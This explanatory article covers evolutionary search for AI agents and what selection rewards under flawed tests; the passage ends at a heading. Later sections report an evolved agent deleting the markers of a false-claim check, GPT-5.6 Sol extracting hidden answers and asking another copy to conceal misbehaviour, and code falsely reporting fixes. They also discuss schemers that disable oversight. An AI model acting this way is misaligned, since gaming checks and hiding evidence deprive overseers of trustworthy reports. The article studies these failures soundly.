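# Evolutionary search and the governance of autonomous AI agents

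## What are evolutionary search and selection, and what have they to do with AI agents?

Evolutionary search is an optimisation method in which a program makes variants of a candidate design, scores them, and bases the next variants on those that scored best. Engineers have long applied it to robot controllers and computer programs, and since about 2022 researchers have also applied it to the text and code that surround large language models. The broader idea behind the method is selection, which means that some variants leave more copies than others, so the mix changes over time. Selection can happen without anyone running a search.

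An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It is built around a language model, but much of its behaviour depends on its prompts (standing instructions in plain text), its tools, its stored memory, and the code that determines what runs when. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) formally describes such a system as a set of modules, each with its own prompt and model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), plus control logic that calls the modules in some order. Apart from the weights, most of this is text, which is very easy to copy and which a search can change without retraining the model.

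### The evolutionary loop

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, evolved prompts for primary-school arithmetic problems. They started from the bare instruction "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". In simplified form, their program works like this:

1. It fills a population with prompts. A language model rewrites the bare instruction many times, each time with a randomly drawn hint such as "Let's think step by step", so the prompts differ from the start.
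2. It draws two prompts at random and scores each by having the model answer 100 training questions with it. The count of right answers is the fitness function, the score that decides which candidates survive.
3. It deletes the lower scorer.
4. It copies the higher scorer, has a language model alter the wording, and puts the altered copy in the empty place.
5. It returns to step 2 and carries on for many generations.

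Suppose prompt A gets 71 questions right and prompt B gets 64. The program replaces B with a reworded copy of A. Nobody needs to know why A did better, or even whether it really is better. When two prompts are tested on separate batches of 100 questions, chance alone often produces a gap of seven. But a prompt that won by luck has to win again the next time the program draws it, so most of the effect of luck averages out over many rounds.

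Evolved prompts can look strange. One of the best arithmetic prompts that Fernando and colleagues found was the word "SOLUTION" with a stray quotation mark, which gave 83.9% right answers, against 80.2% for the best prompt from a rival method. Both scores date from 2023, on a model from that year, and are now only of historical interest. In newer work by Agrawal and colleagues, the evolved prompts are long and readable. One search began with the line "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query" and ended with a page of advice on looking things up in two stages. For instance, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the advice is to search for the region next. Their program adds a new prompt to the pool only if it scores higher than its parent on a small batch of tasks, and it records the parent each time.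 The pool therefore forms a family tree, and any chain of descent within it is called a lineage.

### Language models as mutation operators

A mutation operator makes a new candidate by changing an old one. In genetic programming, the older practice of evolving computer programs, the operator made random edits to the code, most of which broke the program.

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared random edits to a program with edits made by a language model. The test program was a short function that reports whether the sum of four bits is odd or even. The researchers put up to five bugs into it and allowed each method one edit to repair it. The success rate of random edits fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and none repaired all five in 100,000 trials. A small language model trained on programmers' recorded changes from GitHub could repair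 all five. A random edit has to hit on each repair separately, so the probabilities multiply, whereas a model that has seen many human corrections can make several related changes together. The task favoured the model, since four of the five bugs were misnamed variables, which programmers often correct. The paper also tested the model on programs that build simulated walking robots, for which it had no training examples. Starting from one mediocre hand-made walker, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working ones.

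Promptbreeder produces a new prompt, P′, with the operation P′ = LLM(M + P). P is the parent prompt, M is an instruction for changing it (such as "Say that instruction again in another way"), and the plus sign joins the two texts. Fernando and colleagues also evolve M, by giving the model a further instruction for rewriting M.

Because the instruction is written in ordinary language, a designer can ask for a large change or a small one. *EvoX* (2026) distinguishes local refinement, such as tuning a parameter, from structural variation, such as switching to another family of algorithms. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) trained a model to mutate at low, medium or high strength. They found that edits to a plain-language description kept more of the parent's fitness for the same small-to-moderate change in behaviour.

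A designer can also direct the changes. Agrawal and colleagues show the model a transcript of what went wrong, together with the score and any error messages, and ask for a revised prompt. On a test of instruction-following, their search reached 38.6% after 678 trial runs, while reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights, reached 35.9% after 24,000. On competition mathematics, reinforcement learning scored higher, 38% to 32%. Some searches also combine two parents. In the same experiments, this raised the average score for one model and lowered it for another.

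### Why searches keep diverse candidates

A search that always mutates the best candidate tends to get stuck on a local optimum, a design that no small change improves although a quite different design would do better. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on four tasks with one small model, changing only the rule for choosing parents. Always choosing the top scorer raised the average score by 6.05 points, and keeping the top four raised it by 5.11. Their own rule, which keeps prompts that do best on at least one example problem even if their average scores are mediocre, raised it by 12.44. On instruction-following, the top-scorer rule ended with a lower score than the starting prompt. The search had found one improvement early and failed to refine it in its remaining attempts.

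Researchers in evolutionary computing knew about the problem long before language models. A fitness function is deceptive when the route to the best design passes through designs that score badly. According to *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023), algorithms that maintain diversity were originally designed to cope with deception. Two techniques from that period reappear in current systems.

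Islands are separate populations that evolve side by side. *RankEvolve* (2026) uses them to evolve search-engine algorithms. Each new program stays on its parent's island, and at intervals the top fraction of each island's programs migrates to neighbouring islands. If one island gets stuck on a dead end, the others can still explore other solutions.

Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced MAP-Elites in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The algorithm keeps solutions varied by sorting them into a grid. The designer picks the features in which solutions should differ. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) gives the example of weight and cost: a light, cheap design goes into the light, cheap cell. Each cell holds the best design of its kind found so far, and a new design competes only with the one already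 in its cell. A light design therefore survives even when every heavy design outscores it. The algorithm then picks parents at random from the occupied cells. *RankEvolve*, which evolves programs, uses code length and distance from the rest of the population as its two features.

OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, gives each island its own grid. AlphaEvolve also draws on both ideas, although *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that its developers published few details. There is some evidence that the grid helps. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares grids with a plain list of top scorers and reports that its system surpassed AlphaEvolve's results only with a grid. This evidence comes from one system on a handful of mathematical problems, and the title of *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) is a fair warning against generalising from it.

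### Selection without biology

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out what evolution by natural selection requires. The conditions in Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, come to three:

- Individuals in a population differ (variation).
- Offspring resemble their parents in what affects their success (inheritance).
- Different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal propagation).

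None of them requires genes. Lewontin observed that the resemblance could equally come from culture, and that individuals need not compete for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

Lewontin's 1970 version requires fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith shows that this requirement is too strong. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, height spreads, even if being tall brings no advantage in the next generation. He also rejects a condition that some writers add, that variation must be random. On his account, a process can therefore count as evolution, and not just as an analogy to it, even when the variation comes from a language model's edits, which are not random. He also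 holds that biology has no theoretical use for a sharp line between natural and artificial selection.

Prompts meet all three conditions even though they have no intentions. AI products plausibly meet them too. Developers build agents that differ, each new version usually starts from an old one or imitates a rival's, and users and companies keep some versions and drop others. Which traits spread, and how fast, also depends on which qualities lead a version to be copied and how faithfully traits pass from one version to the next.

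### What the designer scores and what gets copied

Fitness in biology means survival and reproduction, but in evolutionary search it is a score that a person defines, usually as a stand-in for something harder to measure. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, recalls an early experiment by Karl Sims, who wanted simulated creatures that could walk and rewarded them for moving forward. Evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and the program copied them because falling moved them forward.

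The search loop works equally well with the score reversed. Agrawal and colleagues rewarded prompts that made a model fail while still containing everything needed to solve the problem. The winning prompt had irrelevant trivia scattered among its instructions (honey never spoils, dolphins sleep with one eye open), and it cut accuracy on a set of competition problems from 76% to 10%.

Selection pressure is any feature of a process or environment that makes some variants more likely than others to be kept or copied. The written score is only one such feature. In the pipeline from *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second AI agent reviews each new program and rejects those that exploit the scoring code. The programs that survive are those that score well and get past the reviewer, and they may or may not be what the designer wanted.

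The speed of reproduction can matter too. In one of Godfrey-Smith's examples, every individual splits into exactly two, but type A does so every day and type B every second day. Both types have the same number of offspring per individual, but A takes over because it doubles each day while B grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a population and leaves 10% more copies per generation than the rest. The easiest way to follow it is by its odds, the ratio of the variant to everything else, which start at 1 to 99. Each generation multiplies the odds by 1.1, so after *t* generations they are 1.1^*t* / 99. The variant makes up half the population when the odds reach 1:

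1.1^*t* = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.2

It takes about 48 generations. The variant has only 9% after 24, so an observer at that point could easily dismiss it, but it has 99% after 96.

The size of the advantage matters far more than the starting share. A variant with a 1% advantage takes about 460 generations to rise from 1% of the population to half, while one that leaves twice as many copies takes seven. With a 10% advantage, starting from one in a million instead of one in a hundred only triples the time, to about 145 generations. Godfrey-Smith's type A, starting at 1%, would reach half in a little over 13 days. Lewontin gives the natural example of the evening primrose, in which one kind of pollen fertilises 2.7 times as many ovules as another. If nothing opposed this, the weaker kind would become ten times rarer in 2.3 generations.

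The calculation assumes a constant advantage, but the advantage often changes. Lewontin thought that selection might usually depend on the make-up of the population. A new variant can also die out by chance while it is still rare.

### Three roles for selection

Developers use selection deliberately to design agents. The search varies an agent's prompts, tools or code and scores each variant on tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, works this way. Researchers also use selection to write rules for groups of agents. Here the search varies a constitution, a ranked list of natural-language rules that the agents follow, and scores each version by how the whole group fares. In both cases a person chose the fitness function and can inspect or change it.

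Selection can also shape agents without anyone planning it. This can happen when agents modify themselves from experience, when companies compete for users, and possibly one day when agents copy themselves unsupervised. Some variants will spread faster than others, and the argument that competition favours selfish AI starts from this. Nobody has written down a fitness function in these cases, so people have to infer what the process rewards from which agents spread.

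## How does evolutionary search design and improve AI agents?

The first searches for better agents, such as Promptbreeder, changed only the agents' prompts. A later method, Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), has one agent write the code of other agents, test them on a benchmark, and use the results to write better ones. The agent that writes the code does not change, so any weakness in how it diagnoses problems affects every generation.

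In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), each agent edits its own code. The name comes from *Goedel Machines*, in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real agents. For example, a new testing tool may help one language model and hinder another, and the only way to find out is to try it. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a benchmark test. They assume that an agent that gets better at fixing other people's code also gets better at editing its own.

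### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The search starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with two tools. One runs commands, and the other can view or overwrite whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The program picks parents from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a software feature request.
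3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, and the edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, to check that it can still edit code. If it can't, the program discards it. If it can, it gets 50 more tasks, and on the main benchmark the most promising children get another 140.
5. The child joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

On the main benchmark, only about half of the children (51.3%) could still edit code.

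The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score and on how many working children it already has. Each agent gets a weight

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is its number of working children. Its probability of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For example, a childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be picked. The weight never reaches zero, so even a poor agent can become a parent.

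Keeping weak agents helps the search escape local optima. In the main experiment, two agents in the best agent's lineage scored lower than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A search that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage at round 4.

### Results, and how far to trust them

Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from Python projects, and Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The underlying models didn't change, so the gains came from the code around them. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing a few lines at a time and replacing a single piece of text. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best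 one. A human engineer might well have added these features. On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent performed about as well as the best independently checked open-source agent.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the top scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
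| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row shows the clearest result. Without an archive, every later agent inherits a bad edit, and the search made almost no progress. The results in the middle rows are less certain. On Polyglot, the full method beat the top-scorer version by 19 tasks to 15. Three repeats of the full method averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its score was fairly stable, but Zhang and colleagues give no standard deviation for the reduced versions.

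The Polyglot column also overstates the final agent's performance. The agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Some of this drop is expected, because the top score among dozens of agents is usually partly due to luck.

Testing the evolved agents under conditions that the search never used is a fairer way to judge the improvements. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified solved 59.5% of that benchmark's tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0%. It also doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%, and with two other models it gained just over one point on Polyglot itself. Some of its edits may have suited only the model it evolved with.

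SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be flawed. Zhang and colleagues chose it because human reviewers had supposedly removed the unsolvable tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). The rise from 20% to 50% is still informative, since the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same tests. But the 50% is a poor measure of how many real bugs the agent can fix, and the search may have favoured agents that suited the faulty tests.

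The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, compared with roughly $10,000 for a run without self-editing or one without the archive. Most of the expense is testing. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, while 60 Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model cost about $5.

### Judging a parent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents that score well, but high-scoring agents don't always have high-scoring descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' own scores with the best score among their descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

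The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its clade, which in biology means an ancestor and all its descendants. It pools the tests taken by every member of the clade and calculates the share passed. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 20 and 22. Agent B solves only 24, but its children solve 33 and 36. The Darwin Gödel Machine would pick A nearly twice as often as B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to select B, whose clade passed 52% of its tests, compared with 40% for A's. This pooled score correlated with later success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after the researchers removed the results that would have made the comparison circular.

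The system uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to edit. It draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that its clade's results make plausible, then edits the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so the system sometimes edits agents from new lineages even when another clade has a higher share of successes.

Wang and colleagues also changed how the search allocates its tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even if the agent fails nine in a row. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one test at a time, mostly on agents that are doing well, and creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This gives about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

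With the same starting agent and a limit of 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. A third system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), reached 50.0% before repeated errors stopped it. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as always using the best agent so far to make the next edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine (517 processor-hours against 1,231), but some of that reduction came from running edits and tests in parallel. The correlations are therefore better evidence for the new way of choosing parents than the final scores are.

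In a larger run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on 207 problems from a related benchmark, none of which the search had used. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved 39.6% with the same model, or about one problem fewer than the evolved agent. The paper's title claims "human-level" agent development, which is fair on this evidence, but the result doesn't show that the search designs better agents than people do.

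The paper also proves that a search could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine if it had an exact measure of how well each clade would eventually do. This result assumes that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable and finding proofs uses no resources. The actual system only estimates how well each clade will do, so it has no such guarantee.

### Later successors

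*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) starts from the same method of choosing parents but changes the evidence that the editing agent sees. In the earlier systems, an agent plans an edit from one failed task. That failure might come from how the agent searches files, edits them or tests its work. If a second failure involved editing but not searching or testing, editing becomes the likely cause. The Mendel Gödel Machine therefore often shows the agent two of its own attempts side by side.

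The program can also show an agent how a member of another lineage handled the same task. If only one of the two solved it, the program edits the one that failed, even if the search had picked the other as the parent. No code passes between them, so the failing agent has to work out what the other did differently and write its own version.

Liu and colleagues report that their search raised the Polyglot score of a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%. Using a simplified mathematical model, they also prove that comparing attempts makes a successful repair more likely. The proof assumes that the comparison isn't misleading, for instance that two failures that appear to share a cause actually do.

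*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) chooses parents by having a judge compare candidates two at a time, so the judge doesn't have to give absolute scores. The program ranks the candidates by their wins, much as chess ratings rank players, and higher-ranked candidates become parents more often.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses a similar loop to improve programs that solve a user's problem, rather than its own code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that the user provides a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes evaluator code that runs each candidate and returns its scores. AlphaEvolve then draws a parent and some other earlier programs from its database, asks Google's Gemini models for an edit, and scores the result. To save time, it can give candidates easy tests first and run harder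 ones only on those that pass.

This kind of evolutionary search works only for problems where a computer can mark the answer, but the marking can be very reliable. One example is multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers). In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of smaller blocks and using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, and anyone can check it with algebra.

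Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. Some improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for instance, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous record. To test whether evolution helped, the researchers had the models edit the original program every time instead of building on earlier results. This did clearly worse on both problems they tried.

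Google has used AlphaEvolve's results in its own business. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. Another program sped up one of the calculations used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it slightly sped up the training of its underlying model. Google made these measurements itself, but outsiders can test the method more easily on the mathematical problems. *CodeEvolve*, an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

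Evolutionary search still requires a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding constraints they hadn't written down and working out what to reward. They often discovered what they had left out only once the search was running.

### What each search may change

The table compares the four systems.

| System | Who sets the fitness function | What a child inherits | What stays fixed | Where people can step in |
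|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers, by choosing a benchmark | The parent's prompts, tools and other code | Model weights, benchmark, rules of the search, sandbox | Reading the archive, stopping the run, going back to an earlier agent |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Researchers, by choosing a benchmark | The same | The same | Reading the record of each edit, stopping the run |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Researchers, by choosing a benchmark | The same, with changes based on other lineages' attempts | Model weights, benchmark, rules of the search | Setting how often each type of edit occurs, reading the archive |
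| AlphaEvolve | The user, by writing an evaluator | The parent program, including earlier edits to the marked parts | Model weights, evaluator, unmarked code | Rewriting the evaluator, checking a program before using it |

A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that limits what the agents can reach. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people choose the goal and can inspect the results, but nobody has to approve each edit. Zhang and colleagues monitored the runs and report no harmful behaviour, although in a separate experiment on hallucination one agent tampered with a check. The model that proposes improvements sees the benchmark's hidden tests, so it could in principle cheat by passing on the answers, but they read the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

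People can review AlphaEvolve's programs before they go into use. Before using the job-assignment rule across its data centres, Google tested it in a simulator on data that hadn't been used in the search. The rule is a few lines long, and Novikov and colleagues say that Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug it. For a low-level change to the code that runs Google's models, experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

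Self-editing agents can be much harder to review, because a child inherits all of its parent's code, including the parts that do nothing. Wang and colleagues print one evolved function that is supposed to repair errors automatically. When a software module is missing, the function only writes a message that it "would attempt to install" the module, then reports that it has attempted a fix. Selection acts on the agent's overall score, so useless code can survive as long as it doesn't lower that score. Some agents also saved records of their edits in files that later agents edited, which produced records of changes to records of changes that the researchers call "mind-bending" to read.

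Newer systems let the search change more. Live-SWE-Agent, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it, alters its own tools while working on a task, so testing it beforehand covers only the initial version. Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to make changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent, as *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* explains. The reviewer provides an assessment on each task before the full benchmark test, so part of the feedback that guides the search also changes, although the benchmark remains an outside check.

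## What does selection favour when the test is imperfect?

A candidate in an evolutionary search should score well by doing the task, but it can also do so by exploiting a fault in the test. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking or objective hacking, means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what its designers wanted. It doesn't require any intention to cheat. If exploiting a fault earns some variants a higher score than doing the task would, the search copies those variants.

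Lehman separates this from harmful side effects. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase while crossing an office has still done its job, but its fitness function left out the vase. If the function instead counts each mess the robot cleans up, the robot can score highest by making new messes to clean up, and the office never gets clean.

### Loopholes in the fitness function

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 accounts from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. They think the most common surprise is that researchers selected for something other than what they intended. Karl Sims's falling creatures are one example. He solved the problem by letting each body settle before measuring its speed.

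Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump, but both of his measures failed. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground, and some evolved a heavy top on a long pole. Without jumping, these creatures scored nearly ten times as well as the earlier jumpers by toppling head first and swinging their foot into the air.

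GenProg repairs other programs by evolving candidate fixes and scoring each one by how many tests it passes. In one trial, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg's version always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. Returning an empty list takes a much smaller change than repairing the program, so a search is likely to find it sooner. In another experiment, one variant deleted the files that held the correct answers. Because of how the researchers had written the test, every program in the population then got a perfect score, and the search could no longer use the scores to compare programs.

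Sometimes the fitness function leaves out a constraint that every expert knows. One evolved design for an optical system was twice as good as the best published solutions, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Researchers usually deal with a loophole by changing the fitness function and running the search again, which may expose another loophole. According to Lehman, they often don't report these failures, because they happen before the final experiment and look like the researcher's own mistakes. The published cases therefore show that gaming happens in many kinds of search, but not how often.

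### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to know how they adapt to frequent mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

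As Lehman and colleagues describe, copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, which differed from those in the normal environment. Some mutants stopped copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared, so they passed the test, and in the normal environment they copied themselves faster than their parents.

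He then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but rates kept rising. An organism could speed up its copying by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time, at random. Because the system tested each organism only once, one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow. If it passed, about half of its copies would run faster in normal conditions. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

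These programs were far too simple to understand that they were being tested. Deleting every mutant that showed its speed selected for fast mutants that the test failed to detect.

### An agent that defeated a check for false claims

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar failure in an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. They wanted the system to correct a fault in its underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When working from very long text, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result without running anything. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

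Each agent attempted three coding tasks. On each task it could earn up to one point for making no false claims of this kind. If it made none, it could earn up to one more for using real tools throughout. The final score was the average across tasks, so the maximum was 2.0. The researchers used special markers in the agent's records of its tool use to detect false claims.

In a run of 150 rounds, Agent 96 scored 1.67 and partly solved the problem, after its lineage had tried remedies such as deleting invented results from the text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, but its model still made false claims. The agent had removed the markers the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

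Agent 114 may have disabled the check by accident while tidying its code, rather than to cheat. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and a comment in agent 114's new code describes the edit as a switch to a more structured format. Its score would be 2.0 either way, and on score alone it was the better parent. Hiding the check did help, since gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it. The experiment was a single run scored on three tasks, so it can't show how common such tampering is, but it does show that a search can produce it even when the agents can't read the check.

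### How much a score depends on the treatment of cheating

Organisations that test commercial AI models also have to decide how to handle gaming. METR (2026), which evaluates advanced models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026. The result is a "50% time horizon", which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

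METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
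|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. At 11.3 hours, the model would be roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer points out, and at 270 it would be far ahead. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is well beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

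In an evolutionary search, the same choice about how to score cheating would determine which candidates reproduce. Counting cheating as success rewards it directly. Counting it as failure is better, but testers can only penalise the cheating they detect, so this rule favours both candidates that solve the task honestly and candidates that cheat undetected.

### What repeated screening leaves behind

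Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate agents: 900 are safe, 90 are openly unsafe, and 10 are unsafe in ways the test can't detect. Each round of testing removes 90% of the openly unsafe agents and passes all the others.

| | Safe | Openly unsafe | Unseen | Unseen as a share of the unsafe | Unsafe as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| After one round | 900 | 9 | 10 | 53% | 2.1% |
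| After two rounds | 900 | 0.9 | 10 | 92% | 1.2% |

Among the unsafe candidates, the ratio of the unseen kind to the open kind starts at 10 to 90. Each round multiplies this ratio by ten, so it is 10 to 9 after one round and 10 to 0.9 after two.

The test is still worth running, because two rounds cut the number of unsafe candidates from 100 to about 11. But 1.2% of the survivors are unsafe, and further rounds cannot bring that below 1.1%. The drop in the rejection rate, from 8.1% in the first round to 0.9% in the second, could mislead someone into thinking that hardly any unsafe candidates remain.

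The example assumes that the test works equally well in each round. If nine openly unsafe candidates passed because the test often misses their fault, a second round will remove fewer of them. Even if the test caught one in ten of the unseen kind per round, they would still make up 50% of the unsafe candidates after one round and 90% after two.

Screening alone raises the share of candidates with the unseen fault only slightly, from 1% to 1.1% of the population. The share can grow much larger if a search then copies the survivors and the fault also raises their scores. If these candidates were copied 10% more often than the others, they would make up half the population after about 47 generations.

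METR has a related worry about future models. GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious. For example, OpenAI discovered and reported the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This partly reassured METR that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If later models show far fewer faults, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection. They could equally be better behaved, and the number of visible faults alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

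### The behavioural selection model

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed the behavioural selection model, a theory of which motives an AI system is likely to have after training. Training rewards what a system does, and different motives can lead to the same actions. If two motives lead to the same score, selection favours them equally.

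*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of the two, describes the theory in terms of "cognitive patterns", the parts of a system's thinking that drive its actions. Those actions have consequences, and one possible consequence is that training strengthens the pattern, so that it still influences the system in deployment, when people put it to use. The theory predicts that the patterns whose actions do most to bring this about are the likeliest to survive. Three kinds do especially well:

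- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads almost directly to it, such as a high reward.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal and want to be selected because it would give them power to pursue that goal.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower drives, such as flattering the user or writing the expected answer straight into the code, that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

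Suppose a programming test accepts such a written-in answer. A fitness-seeker supplies one for the reward, a schemer to reach deployment, and a kludge because training strengthened that habit. All three get the same score, but an AI that wants to write working software may score lower, because it sometimes fails where the others pass by cheating. The theory therefore predicts that a loophole puts the intended motive at a disadvantage but gives none of the other three an advantage over the others.

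These differences matter in deployment. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward, perhaps by taking control of the process that assigns it. A schemer might disable oversight or interfere with the training of later models. A kludge is less likely to carry out an unfamiliar plan competently, because its drives suit the situations it was trained in.

### Why the theory needs prior probabilities

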